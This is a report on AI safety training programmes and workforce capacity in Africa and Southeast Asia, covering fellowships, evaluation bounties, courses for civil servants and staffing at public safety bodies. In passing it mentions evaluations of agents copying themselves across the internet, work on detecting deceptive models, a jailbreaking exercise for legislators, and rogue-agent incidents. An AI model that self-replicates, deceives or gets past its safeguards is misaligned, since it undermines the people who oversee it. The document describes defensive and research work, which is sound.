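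### Four organisations and ten fellows

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another. Four organisations contributed to the fellowship, according to its request for donations on Manifund. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation set the research direction, found mentors and pledged $100,000. The University of Cape Town (UCT) provided facilities and research positions through its AI Initiative. PIBBSS, a foreign organisation that had run its own fellowship since 2022, provided the method. Each fellow works with a mentor, and the cohort meets for a retreat at the start and presents its results at the end.

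When the organisers asked for donations, they had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15. They ended up with ten. More than 1,000 people had applied, so about 1 in 100 got in, a much smaller share than at MATS.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists eight countries of origin for the ten fellows: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Since each country had at least one fellow, at most four came from Africa. This mix was partly deliberate. The organisers wanted to open a route into the field for Africans, but also to build an international network with ties to Cape Town and provide a place for researchers who struggle to get British or American visas.

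The ten fellows cost roughly $205,000 in total, or about $20,500 each, which is less than MATS spends per person on stipends and computing alone. Stipends of $3,000 a month made up nearly half of the Cape Town budget, and accommodation another tenth. Only 2% went on computing, about $410 per fellow, but the cloud company Lambda also provided processors. The budget excludes the mentors' time, which their employers presumably paid for, so the full cost was higher.

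The eight mentors the foundation names all work outside Africa, at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Research managers in Cape Town gave the day-to-day help. One of them, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at UCT with a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation. This sensible division of labour gave ten people far more expert attention than WhiteBox could arrange with three mentors. But the mentors were committed only for the length of the programme, so a fellow who wanted to stay in Cape Town after April would have needed a senior researcher there, or a mentor abroad willing to continue without a programme.

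Three projects illustrate the research. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent it faithfully in a discussion with other agents. Omer Abead designed a benchmark for how well agents identify when it is appropriate to share private information with one another. Akash Kundu worked on the game theory of agents that cooperate because they are similar. The first two projects could be useful to anyone who deploys agents, and all three could have been done outside South Africa.

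The foundation's account appeared in June, two months after the fellowship ended. It doesn't say where any of the ten fellows went next, though it would be too early to judge them anyway. The organisers said they wanted to meet a growing demand for safety researchers at UCT, the University of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. On 27 March, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch hosted a workshop with AI Safety South Africa where researchers shared work on AI safety and governance. A good test of the demand for safety researchers would be how many of the ten hold a paid position at one of those universities a year later. Even two would be 20%, and better evidence for local capacity than the number of applicants.

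The fellowship has already had one clear effect in that PIBBSS is coming back. PIBBSS (2026) advertised its own Cape Town fellowship for about 20 researchers, from November 2026 to February 2027, with the same monthly stipend. It is aimed at people who have a doctorate or are close to one, and is open to applicants from every country. PIBBSS lists Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard among the employers of its past fellows. More researchers will pass through Cape Town, and there may be a few more jobs running programmes. Whether South Africans gain much else depends on how many of the places they get and whether any fellows stay afterwards.

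### Building evaluations for the British institute

AI Safety South Africa has also sold safety work to a client, which few training groups manage. In late 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered bounties for new evaluations to test whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks without help, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted to buy scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and correct its mistakes.

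Applicants first sent in a design. If the institute's technical staff liked the design, the applicants received regular feedback and £2,000 for computing while they built the evaluation. The institute paid the bounty only if the finished evaluation met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical task.

Leo Hyams, the founder of AI Safety South Africa, led a team of four that completed four bounties. At the advertised rates, four typical tasks would have earned £12,000 to £60,000 and taken 60 to 600 hours, or at most about a month of full-time work for each team member. The two Condor Camp participants who worked on evaluations for the institute did so through this group.

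Building evaluations is clearly a safety function, and a public body was paying for it, but through a bounty rather than an operational role. The institute accepted no work after 15 March 2025, and a team whose evaluation fell short would have received only the money for computing. People with savings or another job can take that risk more easily than a recent graduate.

The relationship continued in another form when AI Safety South Africa later won a $134,000 grant from the institute's Challenge Fund for research on the science of evaluations. At the fellowship's rate of $3,000 a month, that would pay for about 45 months of work, or nearly four people for a year, before other costs. In February 2026 the group still described evaluations research as part of its work, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), a record of a public discussion in India.

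Bounties take much less senior staff time than supervising a junior researcher, because senior staff only review a design and a finished evaluation. Nobody needs a visa to do the work, either. If the institute bought evaluations every few months instead of once, a small team in Cape Town could plan around these purchases, and its members would build a record that other employers could check.

Few of the people the group trains get paid work of this kind. AI Safety South Africa has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Hyams says he has helped at least ten people make major career decisions to move into AI safety. His examples are a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses; a MATS fellow, who was still in training; and some people with published papers, who may or may not have been paid for the research.

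### The African Hub's targets and results

The same university has a larger, government-funded project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. It opened in October 2025 with a plan for three years of research, training and policy work, according to TechAfrica News (2025). The UCT AI Initiative leads the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, and Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office fund it, according to the initiative's *About the Hub*. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* reports that a senior British official at the launch hoped it would become a "centre of gravity" for African-led research.

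The targets appear on a confusingly titled page, *Impact & Outcomes*, which names no publications, researchers or countries. The table compares the targets with what the Hub and its partners have reported.

| Area | Target | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Research | At least 6 interdisciplinary publications | A white paper on African AI safety, written before the Hub existed |
| Training | At least 20 researchers from 7 or more countries | Plans for courses, workshops and fellowships |
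| Policy | Influence in at least 2 African countries | No country named |

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes the white paper in the same paragraph as the Hub, but places it before the partnership with UCT, so it is not a product of that partnership. The centre's other achievements that year, such as a free online course with more than 1,000 registrants, came from other projects.

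The Hub has reported almost no results, which isn't damning one year into a three-year grant. The larger problem is that it could meet every target without anyone getting a job. "Reaching" 20 researchers could mean supervising their work for a year or running an afternoon's workshop. The Hub's most promising plan is a 12-month fellowship with mentors from around the world, which is long enough for a university to decide whether to keep someone. The UCT AI Initiative's *Professional Development* lists the fellowship alongside workshops on red-teaming (trying to make an AI system misbehave) and a curriculum for policymakers, but doesn't give the number of places or mention pay.

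UCT has also begun to address researchers' lack of computing power. Jonathan Shock, who directs the AI Initiative, announced the African Compute Initiative at the discussion in India. It will share processors and cloud services with researchers at other African universities. Someone who trained in Cape Town and returned to Khartoum or Kampala could then more easily continue technical work, provided that a university there employs them.

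### ILINA's junior scholars in Nairobi

ILINA has been training people since about 2022, longer than most local programmes. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has a law degree from Strathmore in Nairobi and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

ILINA Program (2024) describes that year's programme, in which undergraduates could take a 12-week seminar in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates attended the seminar and then spent about three months on a mentored research project, working at least 20 hours a week. ILINA paid each graduate $3,500, or roughly $14 an hour for the project work if they did the minimum hours, compared with less than a dollar an hour at WhiteBox. At the time, the subjects included animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI.

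In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA later asked for money to pay each fellow a $12,000 stipend, closer to what fellowships elsewhere offer, and to send fellows to conferences. After some money had come in, the request was still $79,950 short of its goal, the equivalent of more than six stipends.

Grace Chege was a junior research scholar when she spoke about AI safety at an American think tank in February 2025, according to the transcript of Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Gathoni Ireri, who has a psychology degree from a university in Nairobi, studies policies against manipulation by AI. Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* lists her as a junior research scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at UCT's AI Initiative.

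The third, a technical researcher who writes as ashioyajotham, describes his work in *Now* (2026). As a junior research fellow at ILINA, he is building a system that detects deceptive behaviour in a model and corrects it by changing the model's internal signals while it runs. He is testing whether this works in Swahili. He also does research for a programme of Amnesty International Kenya and manages partnerships for a group of software developers.

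A salaried scholar would hold an operational role, but ILINA doesn't say how many scholars it has or how long their contracts last. Ireri is the strongest example of a placement because a second African institution has given her research work. But she holds two junior positions, and the person in the other case holds three, so possibly none of these jobs is full-time.

ILINA's record with its alumni is harder to assess. In 2024 it named three programmes that alumni had gone on to, all of them further training: the research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. On Manifund it claimed that alumni had also gone to work at leading AI governance organisations, but it named none and gave no numbers. Its first fellows finished about four years ago, so funders could now learn a good deal from a list of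 every fellow's present job. Few other programmes in this field are old enough for such a list to be as informative.

A research group that trains its own staff has to balance keeping them against making room for new trainees. Suppose it can pay six people at a time. If it keeps all six, it can't take new trainees the following year unless its budget grows. If it replaces them every year, it trains 60 people in a decade, but all of them need jobs with other employers. It might instead keep one or two each year as future supervisors, though the rest would still need jobs elsewhere.

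### Who chooses the topics?

Both groups get most of their money from abroad, and it is tied to particular research subjects. The UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) announced three research areas before applications for the Cape Town fellowship closed: preventing dangerous collusion between AI systems, keeping people in control as AI takes over more of society's work, and using AI to help people cooperate. Applicants could also propose their own project, but the Manifund request said donors would have to support fellows who worked on other subjects.

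ILINA's early history is similar. Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. Nearly all the topics listed in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* concerned catastrophic or existential risk. One was how to make governments in poorer countries more concerned about existential risks from AI. A researcher who takes this topic has to assume that those governments worry too little, which she might reasonably want to investigate first.

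Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who helps draft Kenya's AI policy, thinks the international AI safety agenda misses much of what goes wrong in Africa. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use the system. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of loans, or a medical translation tool may fail in a language that nobody tested. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms.

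She doesn't dismiss model risks. But a country with a few dozen safety researchers might want most of them to study problems that laboratories abroad will overlook. Foreign donors are unlikely to reach that balance if each funds its own priority.

In practice the two agendas overlap more than the argument suggests. Testing safety controls in Swahili serves both, as does research on manipulation before an election. Some skills also carry over. Someone who has built a benchmark for how agents handle private information could probably test a bank's chatbot, whereas a specialist in the game theory of similar agents would have more to learn. The choice of topic therefore matters most for people who will look for work locally, because a bank in Johannesburg might conceivably pay for an audit of its credit scores but won't pay for research on cooperation between hypothetical agents.

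### Buyers, imports and the Global South network

The bank might not pay for the audit, though. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues that South Africa loses its best AI researchers to other countries because local organisations want too little technology built from the ground up and import it instead. iAfrica reports that South Africa ranks among the top 13 countries in AI computing capacity, so a lack of hardware is not an obvious explanation for the loss.

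Marivate has some experience of the problem as a co-founder of Lelapa AI in Johannesburg, which made a small language model for isiZulu, Swahili, Hausa and other African languages. He says a lack of local investment has slowed progress. He also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because more demand for local technology would mean more customers for Lelapa. The article gives no figures on how many researchers leave or what they did before.

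His argument applies most directly to people who build AI. An organisation that imports its systems has little need for builders, but it has more need of people who can test those systems, because it had no part in designing them. Imports mostly don't create safety work, though, because buyers can skip the tests. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) quotes Amir Banifatemi, the chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, as saying in February 2026 that "there is no penalty of not being safe". An organisation that won't lose money or a licence over an unsafe system doesn't need to hire anyone to find its faults.

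Governments could change this, but Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said at the discussion with AI Safety South Africa that most African governments have neither a comprehensive AI policy nor the technical staff to carry one out. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute when the UCT AI Initiative's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* summarised the white paper. ILINA's graduates in Nairobi therefore have hardly any vacancies to apply for, even though there is plenty of work for them to do.

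Kenya may create some paid jobs for AI evaluators. On 22 September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic that covers training, research, public services and the evaluation of AI systems. iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the two sides announced no funding, tools or timetable. Earlier that month, Anthropic reported that it had itself found someone in Kenya using its model Claude to write batches of 50 political posts ahead of the 2027 election. The posts apparently did not reach real users. If the declaration leads to paid jobs for Kenyan evaluators, ILINA would be an obvious place to look for candidates, but the announcement doesn't commit either side to that.

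Banifatemi made his remark at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, on 20 February 2026 in India. Its founders include the Global Center on AI Governance, Digital Futures Lab, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued that many countries are unlikely to get safety institutes soon, and that independent organisations close to where people use AI can find risks that laboratories miss. She announced five projects for the coming year:

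- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems;
- better methods of evaluation, beginning with effects on labour markets;
- tests of whether AI tools for health care help doctors.

None of the five appears to have produced a published result by early October 2026, though the founders have until February 2027 to keep their promise. The Global Center on AI Governance's annual report lists publications only up to the month of the launch, so it doesn't cover later work. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, and asked them to coordinate rather than compete. Each additional network also means more meetings for the few people in these groups.

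The guidelines for buyers are the project most likely to lead to jobs in Cape Town and Nairobi. If a health ministry had to see test results in Swahili before it bought a diagnostic chatbot, it would need someone to run the tests and someone else to check them. The ministry or the supplier would pay for this safety work from an ordinary budget, so it would continue after a foreign grant ended.

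## Training civil servants in Southeast Asia

A ministry that needs someone to test a chatbot in its country's language can hire a graduate of a programme like ILINA or train one of its existing staff. Charities, United Nations agencies, business groups and foreign governments offer training to officials in Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) countries.

Officials already have paid jobs, so they skip the job offer and its acceptance, two of the seven steps between applying to a programme and making lasting use of the training. But an official who returns from a course still needs duties that are relevant to it, a superior who lets her apply what she learned, and enough time in the post to do so.

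Suppose that 40 officials start a course and 36 finish. Of those 36, 12 do work related to AI. Six of the 12 have a superior who lets them change how they work, and three of those six are still in the same post a year later. The trainer could truthfully report that all 36 graduates have jobs, even though only three meet all these conditions.

The placement rate is a poor measure for officials. A regulator who was already writing AI rules held an operational role before the course, and a procurement officer may never hold one but could still add a safety test to a tender. It would be more useful to ask officials a year later what they had decided or done differently, and to ask the same of officials who applied but didn't get in.

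### How soon officials move on

Many civil services move their generalists to a new post every few years. If a posting lasts three years and officials take a course at random points in it, they have an average of 18 months left to use what they learned. An official who takes the course in her first month has almost twice as long. Choosing participants who have just started a relevant job could therefore do as much good as improving the teaching considerably.

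Rotation also makes training a permanent expense. A unit of six people on three-year postings has to train two replacements every year, so a donor who pays for one excellent course covers the unit only briefly. Written procedures help because a successor can follow a checklist for testing a chatbot without having met its author.

A government keeps some of the benefit of training when an official changes ministries. Someone who moves from the digital ministry to the health ministry, for example, may ask better questions when the health ministry buys a diagnostic system. The trainer should decide before looking at the results whether it wanted to strengthen one office or the whole government, because that determines whether such an official counts as retained.

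### AI Safety Asia's fellowship and workshops

AI Safety Asia (AISA), a nonprofit founded in 2024, trains officials and people who might advise them. Its pilot fellowship, AISA Scholars, lasted 12 weeks and was open to Southeast Asian government employees and to early-career researchers. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AISA Governance Academy* (2025), it aimed to teach participants to do policy research, manage risks and make informed decisions about governance. AISA also wanted to train mid-level and senior civil servants, beginning in the Philippines and Indonesia.

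It makes sense to teach researchers and officials together, because researchers can find out what a ministry needs to know and officials can meet someone to call about a technical paper. But their results should be counted separately, since researchers still have to find jobs and officials have to get permission to use what they learned. The directory entry doesn't give the number of fellows or any selection criteria beyond the intended audience. It dates from May 2025, so it doesn't cover any later duties or decisions.

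AISA's larger published figure is hard to interpret. In a press release, AI Safety Asia (2026) claimed to have "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024. Engaging someone can mean much less than training them. DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable* (2024), a notice from a Philippine government science institute, announced a 90-minute online discussion that WhiteBox also supported. If AISA counts everyone who attended its events, it counts an official who listened to that discussion the same as one who completed 12 weeks of training.

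AISA held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, and *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) drew on them for a survey of policy in the region. The paper's acknowledged contributors include officials from Cambodia, Timor-Leste, the Philippines and Singapore. Some of the officials were probably teaching AISA. Consulting them is a good way to find out what governments need, but it is not evidence that they gained a skill.

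AISA's session for parliamentarians and their staff takes one morning. The session plan, *Building National Capacity*, allows three and a quarter hours, excluding coffee, to cover what drives the growth of AI, how to talk about language models, which harms affect constituents and how other countries govern AI. That is far too much for one morning. The best part is probably an exercise in "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, because legislators who have broken a safeguard themselves will be harder to reassure with a supplier's promise that the product is safe.

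Legislators' actions after a session are also easier to track than civil servants'. Legislators don't need a superior's permission to ask a minister a question or propose an amendment, and most of what they do is on the public record. AISA could search debates and bills from the year after the session for attendees' contributions, and compare these with the contributions of colleagues on the same committees. Attendees may already have been more interested in AI, so the search should also cover the year before the session.

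Another AISA project, RAISE SEA, uses AI to help model possible disasters, such as an accident caused by a misaligned system. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) describes workshops in which leaders work through these scenarios and write "Preparedness Playbooks". A government that adopted and rehearsed a playbook would still benefit from it even if every participant had since moved to other posts.

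AISA seems to put as much weight on relationships as on skills. In its press release, it argues that governments lack working channels between the people responsible for technical evaluation, and that regulators who trust one another can compare information before a crisis gets worse. This is plausible, but staff rotation is particularly disruptive to these relationships. With staggered three-year postings, two-thirds of officials are still in place after a year, so the chance that both people in a given pair remain is four in nine. After two years it is one in nine. Regular meetings would help, as would a duty phone line assigned to the office rather than to an individual.

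### Clingendael's four days on AI diplomacy

The Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank that also trains diplomats, gave officials and diplomats from ASEAN countries a four-day online course in December 2025. Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes sessions on civil and military AI governance, disinformation, and the use of AI in diplomats' own work. In a group assignment, participants also had to identify the most pressing AI risks for their institutions, judge how useful existing governance instruments were, and find practical ways to reduce the risks or use the opportunities in their daily work.

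The assignment suits such a short course because it makes participants think about their own offices while they can still ask an expert. Diplomats may also be able to use the material soon, since a negotiation on AI could be only weeks away. However, negotiation can reduce risk only less directly than evaluation or enforcement, because it must first lead to rules that someone applies, which takes years and involves many other people.

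In a twelve-week course, unlike one of four consecutive days, a fellow can try an idea at work, find that the legal department objects, and bring the objection to the next session. But a busy official can get leave for four days much more easily than she can set aside time for three months. If the longer course takes only officials with few responsibilities, it may achieve less than a shorter one for their superiors. One compromise would be to spread Clingendael's four days over two months.

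Clingendael published its account about two months after the course. The account praises the participants' openness and commitment but omits how many there were and what they did afterwards. Two months may be too soon for a change in policy, but Clingendael could have asked by then whether anyone had shown the group's assignment to a superior.

### Two or three officials from each country

United Nations agencies offer several courses. APCICT, the UN's training centre for information technology in Asia and the Pacific, announced a three-day course in Manila for January 2026, *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, that combined trustworthy AI with practice in writing prompts. The Philippine Senate had asked for the course, which is encouraging because an employer that asks for training is more likely to let staff use what they learn.

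The International Telecommunication Union's course on AI governance has the most demanding assessment. ITU Academy requires participants to score at least 70% on each quiz in an online phase that opened in November 2025. They then spend a week in Bangkok, where group work and simulations count for 60% of the mark, and a roadmap for AI governance and a final reflection count for 40%. Participants need 70% overall for a certificate, so earning one takes more than attendance. The roadmap could also be useful at home if the official's ministry agreed beforehand to read it.

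The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs a three-year project with South Korean partners and a civil service centre in Astana. The project's 12 countries include Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines, according to UNDP's *AI’s potential in the public sector was discussed in Cambodia*. UNDP's *AI and governance* (2025) describes a project event in Seoul, and its *Using AI in the public interest* (2026) describes a workshop in Tbilisi for a similar group of countries. UNDP also trains officials in data governance with UNESCO, according to a university newsletter notice, SUFE's *Governments advance rights-based data governance to unlock inclusive AI futures*.

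China offers training through several kinds of organisation. The World Internet Conference (2026), which has its headquarters in Beijing, opened a programme on AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong with three lectures and a discussion with security companies. The Star's *Advancing AI partnerships* (2026) reports on a China-ASEAN training programme and seminar organised by the Chinese Association of Automation, two engineering bodies and two universities in Malaysia. Given its organisers, the programme may have attracted more engineers and academics than civil servants. The newspaper's account of the welcome address mentions the new ASEAN AI Safety Network, which has its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, and a position paper on construction.

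Singapore also trains foreign officials. IPOS International's *MFA x JSPP21 2025* (2025) describes a course on AI and data governance attended only by senior officials. The US-ASEAN Business Council, an American business group, helped organise the largest of these events, according to Daily Tribune's *Gov’t pushes practical AI adoption training* (2026).

| Course or event | Participants | Where they came from |
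|---|---|---|
| Seoul, October 2025 (UNDP) | more than 30 | 12 countries |
| Tbilisi, June 2026 (UNDP) | more than 40 | Central Asia, the Caucasus and Asia-Pacific |
| Data governance, UNESCO and UNDP (SUFE) | nearly 50 | 23 countries |
| Hong Kong, April 2026 (World Internet Conference) | nearly 40 | 16 countries and regions |
| Singapore's five-day course, 2025 (IPOS International) | 21 | ASEAN, Oceania and the Indian subcontinent |
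| Pasig, Philippines, April 2026 (Daily Tribune) | more than 180 | 64 Philippine agencies |

Where the number of countries is known, the international courses trained two or three people from each. Even the large Philippine event had fewer than three participants per agency. An official returning from such a course may have no colleague who attended it, and if she is moved, her country may lose half its trained group. Ten people from one regulator could share the work, check one another's judgement and continue if two of them left. However, organisers have diplomatic reasons to invite many countries, and people from different governments can learn from one another.

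Much of this training teaches officials to use AI rather than to control its risks. The Pasig workshop taught agencies to deploy AI systems securely, and the Daily Tribune presented it as a move from planning to deployment. In August 2026, the heads of ASEAN's civil services pledged to strengthen officials' ability to handle AI, mainly to improve public services, according to Xinhua's *ASEAN civil service chiefs commit to AI, innovation for better public services* (2026). Their statement also called for accountability and the protection of personal data.

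Learning to use AI well can prevent accidents. An official who knows that chatbots invent facts is less likely to use one to decide benefit claims. But successful training in AI adoption also creates more systems to check. If each of the 64 agencies in Pasig deployed one new system, the Philippines would have 64 more systems to evaluate with the same number of evaluators.

### AI Ready ASEAN: millions of learners, little safety work

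AI Ready ASEAN is a public education programme that the ASEAN Foundation runs with a $5 million grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. By February 2026, it had reached more than five million people, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). The programme does different things from AISA's, so this figure is not directly comparable with AISA's 2,000.

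The ASEAN Foundation's website lists the programme's separate targets for people who receive some introduction to AI and people who take longer training.

| Group | Target for 2024 to 2026 | Reported by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached or "inspired" | 5.5 million | more than 5 million |
| In-depth training | 800,000 | more than 100,000 |
| Master trainers, who teach the others | 2,000 | more than 3,000 |

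Only about 2% of the people reached had completed the in-depth training, which lasts 12 hours according to AI Singapore, a national research and training programme that recruits for it. The alternative is a one-hour introductory session. If everyone else took that session, the average was about 1.2 hours of training per person. The grant works out at about a dollar per person, which is a reasonable price for introductory training.

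The programme was ahead of its target for trainers but far behind on in-depth learners. Each master trainer receives 20 hours of preparation and agrees to teach at least 120 people within ten months. At that rate, 3,000 trainers would teach at least 360,000 people, but the reported total is about 100,000, or 33 per trainer. Some trainers may still have had months left, and others may have dropped out. The original targets of 2,000 trainers and 800,000 learners would have required 400 learners per trainer, more than the 120 minimum.

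The figure of 800,000 has also appeared with a different meaning. Google's *Turning AI momentum in Southeast Asia into tremendous economic growth*, from about October 2025, credits the programme with giving more than 800,000 young people, educators and parents "essential AI literacy skills". That can't refer to graduates of the 12-hour course, who numbered just over 100,000 four months later. A reader who compared Google's number with the target could easily conclude that the programme had met it a year early.

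Hardly any of this training prepares people for AI safety work. The learners are young people, teachers and parents, and the ASEAN Foundation's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026) covers the programme in its chapter on digital literacy. A few of them presumably work for regulators, but the course teaches them to understand and use AI responsibly, not to audit it. According to SunStar's *Asean AI program to train 1.7M learners, educators* (2026), the second phase will train 1.7 million students, school teachers and university staff by 2028, and will also concentrate on using AI, in this case for study, research and work.

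The programme never promised to train evaluators, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not doing so. But a government or donor would be mistaken to treat its five million learners as progress towards being able to investigate an AI incident, because a country can teach millions of people what a language model is without training anyone to test one.

The programme's research offers other trainers a useful warning that people who use a tool every day can easily overestimate how well they understand it. In Việt Nam, 89.3% of students and 81.9% of educators reported using generative AI, and their confidence was high. Yet tests found gaps in their basic understanding, according to Việt Nam News' *AI usage widespread in Việt Nam, but literacy gaps persist*.

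The largest programme for officials, a free online "AI Campus" run by the company Apolitical with support from Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation, also reports gains in confidence. Apolitical (2026) says it has trained 500,000 public servants in 163 countries and that 75% feel more confident in using AI. The Vietnamese tests suggest that these officials could still understand little about AI. In safety work, more confidence without more knowledge could do harm, because an official who overrates her judgement may approve a system she should have sent to a specialist.

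### Randomised trials in Ghana and Pakistan

Two trials outside AI, both of which assigned training at random, give better evidence on whether officials use what they learn.

For *Can Training Improve Organizational Culture?*, Azulai, Rasul, Rogger and Williams worked with Ghana's civil service to add a module to existing courses for mid-level officials. The module encouraged officials to look for ways to make their own offices work better. Some officials took it individually at the civil service's training centre, while teams took a separate version together. Between 6 and 18 months later, the individual training had improved both the culture and the performance of the offices. The team training had weaker effects.

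This shows that a short course can change behaviour at work long after it ends, even without new posts or laws. But the course in Ghana taught officials to do things they already had the authority to do, such as organising their work better. The nearest equivalent in AI is teaching a procurement officer to add three questions about testing to a form. An official who wants to inspect a company's model also needs legal powers, which a course can't provide.

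The weak result for teams also counts against training ten people from one regulator, but doesn't refute it. The module in Ghana was about everyday management, while the main benefit of training a group at a regulator would be keeping technical knowledge when someone leaves. A training provider that expects teams to do better should test that before spending most of its budget on them.

The training tested in Pakistan is closer to what an AI regulator needs. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer taught senior officials econometrics, in particular how to tell whether a policy caused an outcome or merely coincided with it. A comparison group was trained in an unrelated subject. The officials taught econometrics came to value correlations less and evidence from randomised trials more, and were willing to spend more money on evidence from trials. They were also more likely to change their choice of policy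 after seeing a trial's results.

An official who buys an AI system has to make a similar judgement. A supplier might show that hospitals using its diagnostic tool have lower death rates, when the hospitals that can afford the tool were already better. Or it might report an excellent score on a test in English for a system that patients will use in Khmer. Training in how to judge evidence would help officials spot both problems, and would go out of date more slowly than a lesson on the latest models.

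But the officials in Pakistan could choose a policy already backed by good evidence, whereas many AI systems have never been tested in Khmer. When a system hasn't been tested, a trained official can refuse to buy it, buy it anyway, or pay for an evaluation. Only paying for an evaluation creates work for people like the graduates in Manila and Nairobi, and it requires a budget. The trial gives some reason for optimism, because trained officials wanted to spend more on evidence, but getting a finance ministry to release the money is harder.

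### Permission to use the training

In *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that AI policies in the region were largely voluntary as of March 2025, with few enforceable safeguards. Few data protection laws explicitly required a privacy risk assessment before a computer made decisions about people, and in some countries the main oversight mechanisms didn't cover parts of the public sector. Chua and colleagues list a shortage of capacity, poor data and weak cybersecurity among the problems that the region's governments share.

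These problems reinforce each other. A government may hesitate to pass a strict law that nobody can enforce, and officials have little reason to learn enforcement before there is a law. Training a few officials first could solve this if they help draft the law and then stay to apply it. But with three-year postings and a law that takes two years to pass, many of them would move to other posts soon after it took effect.

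Singapore has an easier task because it trains its own staff. Its new Institute of Digital Government plans to train more than 150,000 of the country's roughly 158,000 public officers by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *More than 150,000 public officers to receive AI, data training*. All officers must repeat basic modules on AI, cybersecurity and data protection each year, so those who move to another ministry will have colleagues who also know the basics. By the time the institute opened, 150 senior leaders had received basic digital training, which should make superiors less likely to stop junior officers from using what they have learned.

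The most promising part is the "AI Sprints", workshops in which officers build and test solutions to real problems from their own agencies, so they use new skills almost as soon as they learn them. More than 1,000 officers have taken part since May 2026, or about 0.6% of the public service. Like most of the courses for other governments, the sprints are about using AI to improve services, but an agency could run one on finding faults in a system it is about to buy.

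An external trainer can't make a foreign ministry do any of this, but it can refuse to accept an official until the ministry states in writing which task she will do differently after the course, who will supervise it, whether she has the legal power to do it and how long she is due to stay. If the ministry can't name a task, it probably wants her to get a certificate rather than to change how she works. The answers would also give the trainer something specific to check a year later, at almost no extra cost.

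## Public AI safety bodies: whether there are posts to fill

People who finish a fellowship need a vacancy to fill, unlike officials who take a course and return to their jobs. The obvious public employers are the bodies that governments have set up to test or regulate advanced AI. The three best known are Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

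### How many posts there are

The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and had 14 researchers that year, according to a minister's parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament. By spring 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of Britain's science department (DSIT, 2026). That is a net gain of roughly 35 people a year. A New York Times article republished in The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reports roughly 100 employees in total, which is probably too low because the institute also employs policy and operations staff.

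The institute has £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million but does not say how many people it will pay for. The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Because this is safety work, the unit could become a second British employer of AI safety staff.

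The AI Security Institute's job board had little for beginners in October 2026. Of its eight listings, four only invited expressions of interest, and three others had "senior" or "lead" in the title. Some of the expressions of interest may lead to junior jobs, and the new money had not yet had time to produce vacancies.

The EU AI Office took longer than planned to fill its posts. It was due to start work in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). An undated European Commission page lists more than 125 staff. The Commission told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, so the office may have needed nearly two years to reach its planned starting size.

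Only about half of those people work on enforcement. The two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Much of the rest of the office promotes European AI, which may be useful but isn't safety work.

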